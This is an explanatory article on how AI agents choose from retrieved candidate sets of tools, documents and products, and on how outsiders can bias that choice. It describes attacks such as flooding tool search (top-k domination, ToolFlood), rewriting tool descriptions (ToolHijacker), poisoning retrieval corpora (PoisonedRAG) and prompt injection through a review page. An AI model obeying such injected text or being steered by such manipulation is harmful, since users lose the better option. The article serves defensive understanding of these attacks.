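# Manipulating the options an AI agent chooses from

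## Where do an AI agent's options come from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, reading documents, filling in forms and buying things. The model works only with its context, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. Everything it could use rarely fits, since a tool registry can hold thousands of entries and a shopping service millions of products. Most agent systems therefore work in two stages. The first, candidate generation, is usually a search that narrows the catalogue (everything the search could return) to a handful of options, called the candidate set. In the second, the choice stage, the model picks one of these options or none. Someone who can influence the search can change what the agent does without changing the model or the user's request.

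Recommender systems used this design before AI agents did. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) describes pipelines that draw recommendations from billions of items within milliseconds. A fast but fairly crude first stage screens the items, and a slower, more accurate second stage evaluates only those that pass.

### From a request to a booking

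Farago (2025), in *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*, describes how AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, handles restaurant bookings. If someone asks for a quiet table for four on Friday, for example, it checks several reservation platforms and websites for live availability and shows a curated list. According to Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*, it does this using live web browsing, direct links to partners, Google Maps and the company's database of facts about places and things. The catalogue therefore combines several sources, and a restaurant missing from all of them cannot appear on the list. The user picks a restaurant and finishes the booking through a partner such as OpenTable or Resy, whereas in a more autonomous agent the model makes the final choice.

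*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026), a paper on attacks against tool search, describes the same sequence formally. The agent turns the instruction into a query *q*. A retriever scores catalogue entries against the query and returns the *k* highest-scoring entries, the "top-k", as a candidate set *C*. The model receives *q* and *C*, then either picks one tool from *C* or picks none and answers in ordinary words. If it picks a tool, it also fills in the details the tool needs, such as the date and party size. Another program runs the tool and can add the result to the context, and the next step begins. A single booking may take several rounds, one to find restaurants, another to check times, and a third to reserve a table.

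### How the retriever scores an entry

The oldest method is keyword search, which ranks entries higher when they share words with the query. BM25, a widely used scoring rule, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and corrects for the length of the text. Keyword search can miss relevant entries because people describe the same thing in different words.

Embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the neural network that produces it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *u* and *v*, multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

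cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's guide to retrieval compares this measure with keyword overlap, using the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap and 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 40% on keyword overlap and 28% on cosine similarity.

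An invented catalogue of five tools shows how the choice of search method changes which tools reach the agent. The agent has shortened the user's request to the query "reserve restaurant table". In this example, an embedding has three numbers, standing roughly for restaurants, reserving and everything else. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can interpret them this way.) The query's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every embedding in the example is a vector of length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the query and the table-booking tool, whose embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

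| Tool and description | Embedding | Cosine | Query words shared | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table booking: "Reserve a table at a restaurant" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 3 | 0.0328 |
| Waiting list: "Join the queue at a bistro tonight" | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.0161 |
| Hotel booking: "Reserve a room at a hotel with a restaurant" | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.60 | 2 | 0.0320 |
| Reviews: "Read what diners thought of a restaurant" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 1 | 0.0315 |
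| Weather: "Get the forecast for a city" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.0154 |

With *k* = 2, the embedding search returns the table-booking tool and the waiting list, while keyword search returns table booking and the hotel tool. The model would presumably pick table booking either way, so the difference matters only when the restaurant is full. Then the agent using embedding search can join the waiting list, while the one using keyword search has a hotel tool it doesn't need and must search again or give up. The query didn't include the word "quiet", and neither search returns the reviews, the only source that might have shown whether the restaurant is quiet.

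Hybrid search combines the two rankings. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each entry by adding up 1 / (60 + its rank) from every list in which it appears. The last column of the table uses this method with equal weights. The waiting list ranks second by meaning but shares no word with the query, so it gets no score from the keyword list and drops to fourth. OpenAI uses this kind of fusion in its retrieval service and lets developers give more weight to meaning or to shared words.

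A second scoring model, called a re-ranker, may then reorder the best results before the final cut. It is slower and usually more accurate than the first. An older OpenAI file-search product rewrote the user's question, split complex questions into several searches, ran keyword and embedding searches, re-ranked the results and passed at most 20 passages to the model. A re-ranker can only reorder the results it receives. Given the top three hybrid results above, a good one might move the reviews ahead of the hotel, but it could not add the waiting list, which is not among them.

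Settings other than *k* also affect which options reach the model. OpenAI's current retrieval service returns at most 10 results by default, or up to 50 if the developer asks for them. The developer can also have it drop results below a chosen score, which can leave fewer than *k* options. Another setting rewrites the query, so that a polite sentence about the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height".

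### Tools, documents, products and actions

Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer guide to this feature of its Claude models, gives two reasons for having a first stage. First, searching for tools on demand saves room. The tool definitions for five common workplace services can take up about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any work starts, and searching typically cuts that by more than 85%. Second, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Each search adds an extra exchange, however, and Anthropic considers it typically faster to load everything at the start when there are fewer than about ten tools.

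AI companies build tool search differently, which affects how it can be manipulated. A developer can give Claude up to 10,000 tools whose definitions stay out of its context. Claude then searches their names, descriptions and arguments using BM25 or text patterns, and gets up to five matches by default, though it can ask for more. Developers who want to search by embedding have to build that themselves. Jawad and Brunel assume a retriever that scores tools by embedding, so success rates measured on such a system may not hold for Claude's built-in search. GitHub uses embeddings to route its Copilot coding assistant among hundreds of tools, and keeps a core set of 13.

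OpenAI's *Tool search* hides less from the model, which starts with the name and description of each group of tools and loads a group's contents when they seem useful. Which groups the model loads therefore depends heavily on the wording of one short description for each. Some tools also skip the search. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most used tools permanently loaded, and GitHub keeps the built-in tools of its command-line agent loaded too.

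For documents, the two-stage design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A system retrieves passages related to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The first is the outside sources. In the second, software cuts their text into chunks and computes embeddings. In the third, a retriever, often with a re-ranker, selects evidence, and in the fourth, the system formats that evidence into the model's prompt. In the fifth, the model generates an answer, drawing partly on its training and partly on the selected evidence. In the sixth, the system delivers the answer.

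Web search works the same way, with the web as the catalogue. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude decides whether to search and writes the query, Anthropic's servers run it, and the cycle can repeat. Claude usually needs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. In newer versions, Claude also writes a small program that discards irrelevant results before they reach its context. The reasoning models in OpenAI's *Web search* can also open a page and search inside it. OpenAI gives developers the full list of addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations a reader sees. Repeated searching makes an agent less dependent on any one set of candidates, because it can reword the query if it notices that the first results are thin.

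The product catalogue comes largely from sellers. Merchants send ChatGPT their product feeds through a shared standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Target, Sephora and Best Buy among the participants. Products from Shopify shops come through Shopify's own catalogue. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the selection draws on price and description data, other third-party content, answers the model drafted before it looked at any new search results, and OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI warns that not every available product will appear. When several merchants sell the chosen product, ChatGPT ranks them by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. The initial response typically shows the first merchant's price, which may not be the lowest.

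Actions differ from other options because they can be filtered by permission instead of relevance. A developer may let a booking agent reserve and cancel but not pay. One way to do this is to use the version of OpenAI's tool search in which the developer's application does the lookup and returns a list of tools. Tools outside the list are unavailable to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also support lists of websites that an agent is allowed or forbidden to search, and writing such a list is a way of doing candidate generation by hand.

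### Three kinds of interference

An outsider can interfere with this pipeline in three ways, which call for different defences even though one attack can use all of them.

The outsider can change which options reach the agent. A restaurant-booking tool whose description matches thousands of likely queries will appear in many candidate sets, and because each set has a fixed number of places, it displaces another option each time. At the extreme, every option in the set belongs to the attacker, which Jawad and Brunel call top-k domination. The methods need not look suspicious. Anthropic advises honest developers to put common keywords into their tool descriptions so that Claude finds the tools more easily, and a manipulator can do the same.

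An outsider can also change which option looks best to the agent without changing the set of options. Jawad and Brunel cite earlier work, the Attractive Metadata Attack, in which the attacker keeps rewording a valid and harmless-looking tool description until models call the tool more often. OpenAI prohibits ChatGPT apps from having descriptions that try to influence the model to select them over another app's tools, and it also bans names containing words such as "best" or "official". Enforcing the rule against subtle wording is harder, since every seller's description is meant to appeal.

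The remaining way is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the retrieved material as an instruction. For example, a review page might contain an instruction to book a particular restaurant and ignore the rest. If the model follows it, the model doesn't compare the options.

A detector that looks for hidden instructions can help against the review page, but it does little against a plainly worded entry that merely ranks high. Xu and colleagues make the general point that neither detecting injections nor training the model to behave well prevents someone from poisoning a document collection. Comparing the options fairly doesn't help either if the model never received the better restaurant's tool.

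Published attacks often combine the methods. Jawad and Brunel describe ToolHijacker, which rewrites tool descriptions, typically with injected instructions, so that the attacker's tool enters the candidate set and is then chosen. Xu and colleagues describe document attacks including PoisonedRAG, whose passages are designed to rank high and steer the answer, and HijackRAG, which combines retrieval with an injected prompt. Readers can't tell from a single success rate which stage of such an attack failed, so Jawad and Brunel define separate measures for retrieval and for the final choice.

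The survey by Xu and colleagues roughly shows where researchers have concentrated. Of the 64 attack papers it covers, 42 study attacks that start by planting content before retrieval. Five study tampering with the query, the ranking or the retriever, one studies an attack that works mainly through instructions in retrieved text, and the other 16 study attempts to extract private data. The count for instructions is low partly because the survey sorts attacks by the attacker's first point of entry, and several of the 42 that plant content also put commands in it.

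## Why does control of the options matter if the agent chooses well?

Even a perfect chooser can pick only from the options it receives. Let u(x) stand for how useful option x is to the user, *Y* for the set of every available option, and *C* for the candidate set. A perfect chooser gets max u(*C*), the value of the best option in *C*. If the search had left nothing out, it would have got max u(*Y*). The user therefore loses the difference:

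loss = max u(*Y*) − max u(*C*)

Suppose an agent's retriever returns two tools at a time, normally one worth 0.9 to the user and another worth 0.8. An attacker registers two copies of a tool worth 0.4, with descriptions that match the query better. The retriever then returns both copies instead, the agent picks one, and the user loses 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A more capable model would do no better with these candidates, because both are worth 0.4.

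Real choosers also make mistakes. If the agent picks option *c* from the candidate set, its total loss has two parts:

max u(*Y*) − u(*c*) = [max u(*Y*) − max u(*C*)] + [max u(*C*) − u(*c*)]

A better model or a clearer prompt can shrink the second bracket to zero, but it leaves the first unchanged.

Choosing well still helps a lot when the attack is incomplete. Suppose the attacker takes only one of the two places and the 0.8 tool remains in the other. An agent that always picks the best option loses 0.1, while one that picks at random loses 0.3 on average. If the 0.9 tool remains instead, the perfect chooser loses nothing. An attacker therefore has to push out every good option to defeat a good chooser, which is why top-k domination matters so much.

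The same limit applies to agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a process that generates a pool of possible changes and then tests them. However good the tests are, a worthwhile change can pass only if it is in the pool. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for control over which options exist, which ones appear and how they are framed.

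### The value of saying no

An agent that can decline doesn't have to accept a bad candidate, but how much protection this gives depends on what happens when it declines. Political economists have modeled this situation.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, the agenda setter, who proposes a public budget. Voters can accept or reject the proposal but can't amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes and the setter can't change, such as zero or last year's budget. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

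In a simple example, a single voter wants a budget of 40 and dislikes a budget more the further it is from 40. The voter minds overspending and underspending equally, which lecture notes from the University of Georgia call symmetric preferences. If the fallback is 0, the voter accepts any proposal up to 80, because 80 is no further from 40 than 0 is. The setter therefore proposes 80, which leaves the voter no happier than with no budget at all. With a fallback of 20 the setter can get at most 60, and with a fallback of 30 at most 50. With a fallback of 40 the setter cannot get more than 40.

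The setter's power therefore grows as the fallback gets worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, however, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also suggest that zero-base budgeting, in which a programme starts from nothing at each review, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

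An AI agent can fall back on declining to act. If the restaurants are filling up and having no booking is worth only 0.1 to the user, the agent should use the attacker's tool, which is worth 0.4. If the user can easily book by phone and declining is worth 0.5, the agent should turn down both copies, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Developers can also improve the fallback. A permanently loaded tool worth 0.6 would cap the loss at 0.3, whatever the search returned. Anthropic's advice to keep the most used tools loaded might therefore have a security benefit as well as a practical one.

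The comparison has limits. Rosenthal (1990) wrote in a later review, *The Setter Model*, that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its voters know exactly what they are voting on, and its setter knows what they want. An attacker may know little about the user but can lie about the option, so an agent that accepts can end up worse off than if it had declined. Lupia (1992) found another way uncertainty can hurt voters. Under some conditions, if the setter has a monopoly over the agenda and voters are at all uncertain, their only choice is between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy.

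### Consideration sets

Marketing researchers and economists have long studied people who choose in two stages, first narrowing their options to a "consideration set" of a few products that they then compare seriously. *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) describes a traveller who filters 500 hotels by rating, price and stars, then compares the three that remain. It cites a 1990 study in which shoppers considered, on average, 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinner. It also cites a 1978 study by Hauser in which a model with consideration sets explained up to 78% of the variation in customers' choices, while a model based only on preferences explained about a quarter.

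Akchen and Mitrofanov's own model goes further and leaves out the choice stage almost entirely. Each shopper has a consideration set and buys one of the products in it at random. Suppose 60% of shoppers consider only brands A and B, and the other 40% consider only B and C. Then 30% of shoppers buy A, 50% buy B and 20% buy C. B sells most because every shopper considers it, even if no shopper likes it best. On real grocery sales, this model predicted purchases about as well as much more complex models.

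An outsider who controls the set does not necessarily control three quarters of the choice. People build their own consideration sets, and someone who filters hotels by price has already expressed a preference. A retriever screens options by how well their text matches a query, a cruder test that sellers can influence.

Limited consideration also explains how a larger catalogue can make the chooser worse off. *When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) models this effect formally. In the tool example, the attacker removed nothing from the catalogue, but the two additions kept the agent from receiving the best tool.

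### An AI that misreads the menu

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses an AI that always picks its favourite option but may misread the menu. If the user's menu is *S*, the AI forms its own reading, *I(S)*, and recommends the option it likes best in *I(S)*. For example, a user might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and get one from a political science journal because the AI defines economics more broadly than the user does. Kops and Tsakas compare forming *I(S)* to the retrieval step in RAG.

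They make a mild assumption, called monotonicity, that if one menu contains another, the AI's reading of the larger menu contains its reading of the smaller one. They prove that a single condition, which rules out circular preferences, determines whether an AI of this kind could have made a given set of recommendations. An observer can check this condition without seeing how the AI read the menus. But more than one ranking of the options may fit the same recommendations, so an AI can recommend exactly what the user would have chosen in every observed case and still have different preferences from the user's.

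A stronger assumption is that the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only if the first menu contains the second. The observer can then work out both the AI's preferences and how it reads each menu, but the AI can still recommend something that wasn't on the menu. In one of the paper's examples, the AI mistakes *x* for *y*, *y* for *z* and *z* for *x*, and it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. Offered *y* and *z*, it reads the menu as *z* and *x* and recommends *x*. To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas add the condition that if the AI read its own version of a menu, that version would not change. They prove that the AI then reads every menu correctly and chooses consistently.

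Top-k search doesn't satisfy even the mild assumption. The retriever returned the tool worth 0.9 when the catalogue held two tools, but not after the attacker added two more, so its results from the larger catalogue no longer included everything it had returned from the smaller one. Another result from the same paper does apply to a retriever, because it allows the AI to overlook any part of the menu as long as the AI adds nothing to the menu. In that case the AI's choices reveal nothing about its preferences, since each choice might have been the only option it noticed. Lecture notes from Columbia University make a similar point about a 2012 model of limited attention, in which perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences.

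Someone checking an agent can't tell from the full catalogue and a log of tool calls whether the agent preferred the tools it called or never received better ones. The log also has to include the candidate sets the agent chose from.

### How an agent can escape a bad candidate set

One objection is that an agent isn't limited to its first candidate set. It can decline, search again, try another source or use what it learned in training. The loss formula still applies, but *C* must include the option of declining and everything the agent finds or remembers before it decides. The objection succeeds when these steps add a better option, and how often they do is partly an empirical question.

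Declining all the candidates works if the agent can tell that they are poor. That is hard when a mediocre tool has a plausible description and the agent doesn't know a better one exists. Declining also suits an attacker who only wants to stop people using a competitor's tool.

Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to choose. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of invented documents. In one test, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. GLM-5 refused to choose in 89% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67%, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Claude Opus 5. The documents in this test visibly disagreed, but if an attacker supplies every document, there may be no disagreement for a model to detect.

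Searching again helps if each new search has a real chance of finding a good candidate. The bound that Cai and colleagues prove for self-modifying agents applies here too. If one search finds a good candidate with probability *P*, then *N* independent searches find at least one with probability at most 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*. With *P* = 0.2, five searches succeed at most about 67% of the time. If the attacker's entries fill the candidate set for every wording the agent is likely to try, *P* is zero and searching again doesn't help.

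Reworded queries are rarely independent, because their embeddings are close together and tend to retrieve the same entries. In the extreme case, where every wording works for one request in five and none works for the rest, five searches succeed 20% of the time, the same as one search.

An agent also has to change strategy when a search isn't working. Xiao and Yu gave models a fabricated history of ten search steps that led to a dead end, or an equally long history of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 87% of trials after the neutral history but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models changed strategy less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. Most of the models still usually changed strategy after the dead end.

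A wrong suggestion from the user did more damage to some models. When the user proposed a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, GPT-5.6 Sol's searches found contrary evidence less often, by 41 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Telling the model to look for evidence against its leading answer raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5. These tests used keyword search on documents of about 17 words, where a query that repeats the suggested name finds pages containing that name. The effects on the open web could be quite different.

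In politics, extra rounds of voting can even help the person who controls the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can make a new proposal after each vote, up to a known deadline. In one example, three votes take a legislature from policy *z* to *y*, then *x*, then *w*, the setter's favourite, although all three voters prefer *z* to *w*. This works even though the voters foresee the whole sequence, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. A group of agents that decides by voting might be vulnerable to this, but a single agent with a stable ranking is safe because it can refuse every proposal and keep what it started with.

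A second source of options helps if the attacker can't reach it. Google's AI Mode checks several reservation platforms, so flooding one of them doesn't affect the others. Two shopping services that use the same merchant feed offer much less protection.

What a model learned in training is harder for an outsider to change, because a new catalogue entry can't alter it. If the model learned about a good booking service, it can search for that service by name, which gives the genuine entry a better chance of ranking high. For a factual question, it may not need to search. But it still needs an outside service to book a table, and its training won't have covered services that opened later.

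Models' memory is also biased. For *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to shopping questions for the Italian market. The engines cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The models showed this bias even when they answered from memory, and web search didn't correct it. In a separate experiment, models ranked the same product page lower when it carried an invented brand name instead of the real one.

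The agent's own queries can bring this bias into the search. In *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan examined 60 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. In 21 of the 27 that tested this, ChatGPT's first query named brands that the user hadn't mentioned. When asked for the best note-taking app, for instance, it searched for seven products by name. Brands in ChatGPT's queries reached the final answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that it only retrieved. However, a model that already favours a brand may be more likely both to search for it and to recommend it. The study is also weak evidence because Mohanadasan is a search marketer who sells related services, and all the conversations came from one account in Dubai. The named brands also changed between runs.

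Monaco and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any results, and they found that popular brands have an advantage in that query in some contexts. They also cite earlier work by Chen and Koudas showing that models include brand names from their existing knowledge in their searches. The process may vary by model and type of question. Search Engine Land reported that for product questions, one version of ChatGPT first ran a search to build a list of candidates, then searched for each product separately.

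An agent's queries also influence which qualities it compares. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a user asking for a new mascara, and the system searching both for the best mascaras and for what to look for in one. The second search can bring in buying guides, which may give the agent a standard for judging the products it finds and help it recognise a poor set of candidates, unless the sellers of those products wrote the guides.

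## How much does search ranking change what people and AI agents choose?

A search selects options and also puts them in order. A high rank can help an option in two ways: people and agents are more likely to open it, and they may also favour it among the options they have opened. For something that a buyer opens before choosing, such as a hotel page,

P(chosen) = P(listed) × P(inspected, if listed) × P(chosen, if inspected)

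Suppose a hotel appears in half of the relevant searches, travellers open its page 40% of the time when it appears, and 10% of those who open the page book a room. The hotel then gets a booking from 2% of the searches. If a better rank doubles the share who open the page, bookings double too, even if rank doesn't affect what travellers do once they have read the page. In most experiments on ranking, every option is already on the list, so the share of searches in which an option appears is fixed at 100%.

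### Voters and biased search results

The best-known experiments on people concern elections. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters for *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015). Three took place in San Diego with 102 people each, the fourth was online with 2,100 people across the United States, and the fifth was with 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 national election. The American participants chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Most of these participants presumably knew little about either candidate.

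Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and stated their preference again. In the American experiments, everyone could reach the same 30 results, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture. Placing one result for the other candidate near the top made participants less likely to notice the bias.

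Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This figure is a relative increase. If *p* people in the biased groups supported the candidate favoured by their ranking before searching, and *p*′ did so afterwards, then

shift = (*p*′ − *p*) / *p*

The shift is measured relative to the favoured candidate's initial support. If that support rises from 50 people in 100 to 60, the shift is 20%, although only 10 in 100 changed sides. A rise from 25 to 30 is also a 20% shift. The large American experiment found a shift of 37.1%, which would take a candidate from 50% support to about 69%. The shift was smaller in India, where voters already knew the candidates.

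The effect on a whole election would be much smaller than these figures. Suppose 80% of voters search online, a tenth of those are undecided and evenly split, and the shift is 25%. One voter in a hundred then changes sides, which moves the margin by two percentage points. That could still decide a close election, but the estimate assumes that all of these undecided voters see rankings biased in the same direction and hear nothing to offset them.

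In a 2017 article for AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argued that the reported effect sizes are exaggerated. One reason for caution is that the effects are reported in relative terms. Another is that participants formed an opinion in one sitting, mostly about foreign politicians, and stated it minutes later. Real voters also get weeks of news, advertising and conversation, and many already support a party.

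The basic result has been replicated, but not independently, as two of the replication's four authors had also run the original experiments. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues tested 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning about the bias cut the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the shift.

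Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined. If that is right, rank affects opinion mainly by changing which results people read, so it should matter less when they read most of the list.

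### Being opened and being chosen

Hotel bookings show the same pattern more directly. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) uses an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, so that better hotels were no more likely to rank high. Customers were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but rank had no effect on which of the clicked hotels they booked.

AI agents can open more pages than people do, so rank might affect them less. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than the people. They were still less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the drop was smaller than for people.

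Unlike the human shoppers, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poorer use of information halfway through a long text. A seller in the middle might therefore get more attention from an agent by moving down the list, which would make little sense with human customers.

Wadi and Ma found that position affected the choice itself mainly when models ran at lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle positions in every model that had one. Two people using the same model could therefore face different amounts of position bias if a developer chose a cheaper, lower-effort setting for one of them.

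### AI shoppers with every product in view

Another way to isolate the choice is to show the agent all the products at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) does this with ACES, a simulated online shop. The agent receives a picture of a page with eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one for a typical customer. The picture shows the price, rating and everything else the agent needs, so there are no other pages to open.

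The team used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" at random. They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives product *j* a score *U*ⱼ made up of contributions from its position, tags, price and so on, and converts the scores into probabilities:

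P(*j* chosen) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. That multiplies its odds of being chosen over any given competitor by e^1.224, or about 3.4. Combining the row and column estimates gives each position's share of sales if all eight products were identical. Without any position effect, each would get 12.5%.

| Model | Best position | Worst position |
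|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured, so no single position was best for every agent. The bias could also cost buyers money. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could about double its price without losing sales when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and raise it by about 17% when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

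Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. Allouah and colleagues also found strong position effects when they replaced the page with a ranked list in plain text, so the effect did not come from how the models read pictures. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Agents that receive structured product feeds may therefore have the same problem.

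A "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to buy a product. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the tag lowered the chance to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" tag, which is the shop's endorsement, raised it to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6%, respectively. A shop can therefore influence an agent's choice considerably by openly endorsing a product.

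Advertising can still help a product despite the penalty, because an advertiser usually buys a better position along with the tag. By the paper's estimates, a sponsored product in the top row has about 3.0 times the odds of being chosen as an untagged one in the same column of the bottom row with Claude Sonnet 4, and about 2.2 times with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the penalty almost cancels the benefit of the better position, so the sponsored product's odds are less than 10% higher.

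Small changes to a listing helped some sellers. The researchers first measured each product's share of purchases over 200 trials. They then had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and repeated the trials. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but the most successful one raised an iPhone case's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote a listing at a time, so the gains might be smaller if every seller did it.

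The same researchers later tested successors to these models. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing guide summarising the results, the newer models almost always picked a product that was plainly cheaper or better rated. GPT-4.1 had missed the cheapest item about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Position still had a large effect, but the slot GPT-4.1 favoured most was the one GPT-5.1 favoured least. A single rewrite produced a significant gain in about a third of cases, up from a quarter, and some rewrites backfired.

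Product shares also changed a lot. One Fitbit watch went from about 45% of purchases with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. The figures for the newer models need some caution, because Agile Brand Guide also describes Amazon Basics as the dominant stapler brand, whereas the October 2025 version of the paper lists it among brands that were never selected. But the instability fits an earlier observation by Allouah and colleagues that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release.

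ACES measures only the last term of the formula at the start of this section, as does *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit in which AI assistants chose among five invented hotels. The audit's position effect measures how the assistants respond to the order of a fixed set of hotels. It excludes any advantage a hotel gains or loses when a search produces that set.

### Are agents easier to influence than people?

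In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of AI agents and people using ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent receives them. The researchers changed prices, ratings and persuasive messages, such as claims that a product is popular or scarce. They ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents and also measured how people responded.

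The agents responded far more strongly than people to ratings, prices, persuasive messages and the order of the products. The persuasive messages shifted the agents' choices even when the products were otherwise identical. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents follow simple, brittle rules of thumb and treat a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

Wadi and Ma's finding that rank affects agents less than people concerns which listings an agent inspects, while ABxLab measures which product it chooses, so the two results may not conflict. An agent could open nearly every listing and then choose between two similar products based on their order. The studies also used different models and settings, and reasoning effort might explain some of the gap.

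A large ranking effect also doesn't necessarily harm the user. Suppose two products are identical and an agent always buys the first. Swapping them changes the chance of buying a given product by 100 percentage points, but the user loses nothing. People who pick at random would show no effect of order and do no better. The user does lose if the agent still buys the first product when the second is cheaper or better. The price equivalents from ACES are therefore more informative about harm than the size of an effect between matched products. But effects between matched products do show what a seller can gain, since a seller benefits from winning every tie.

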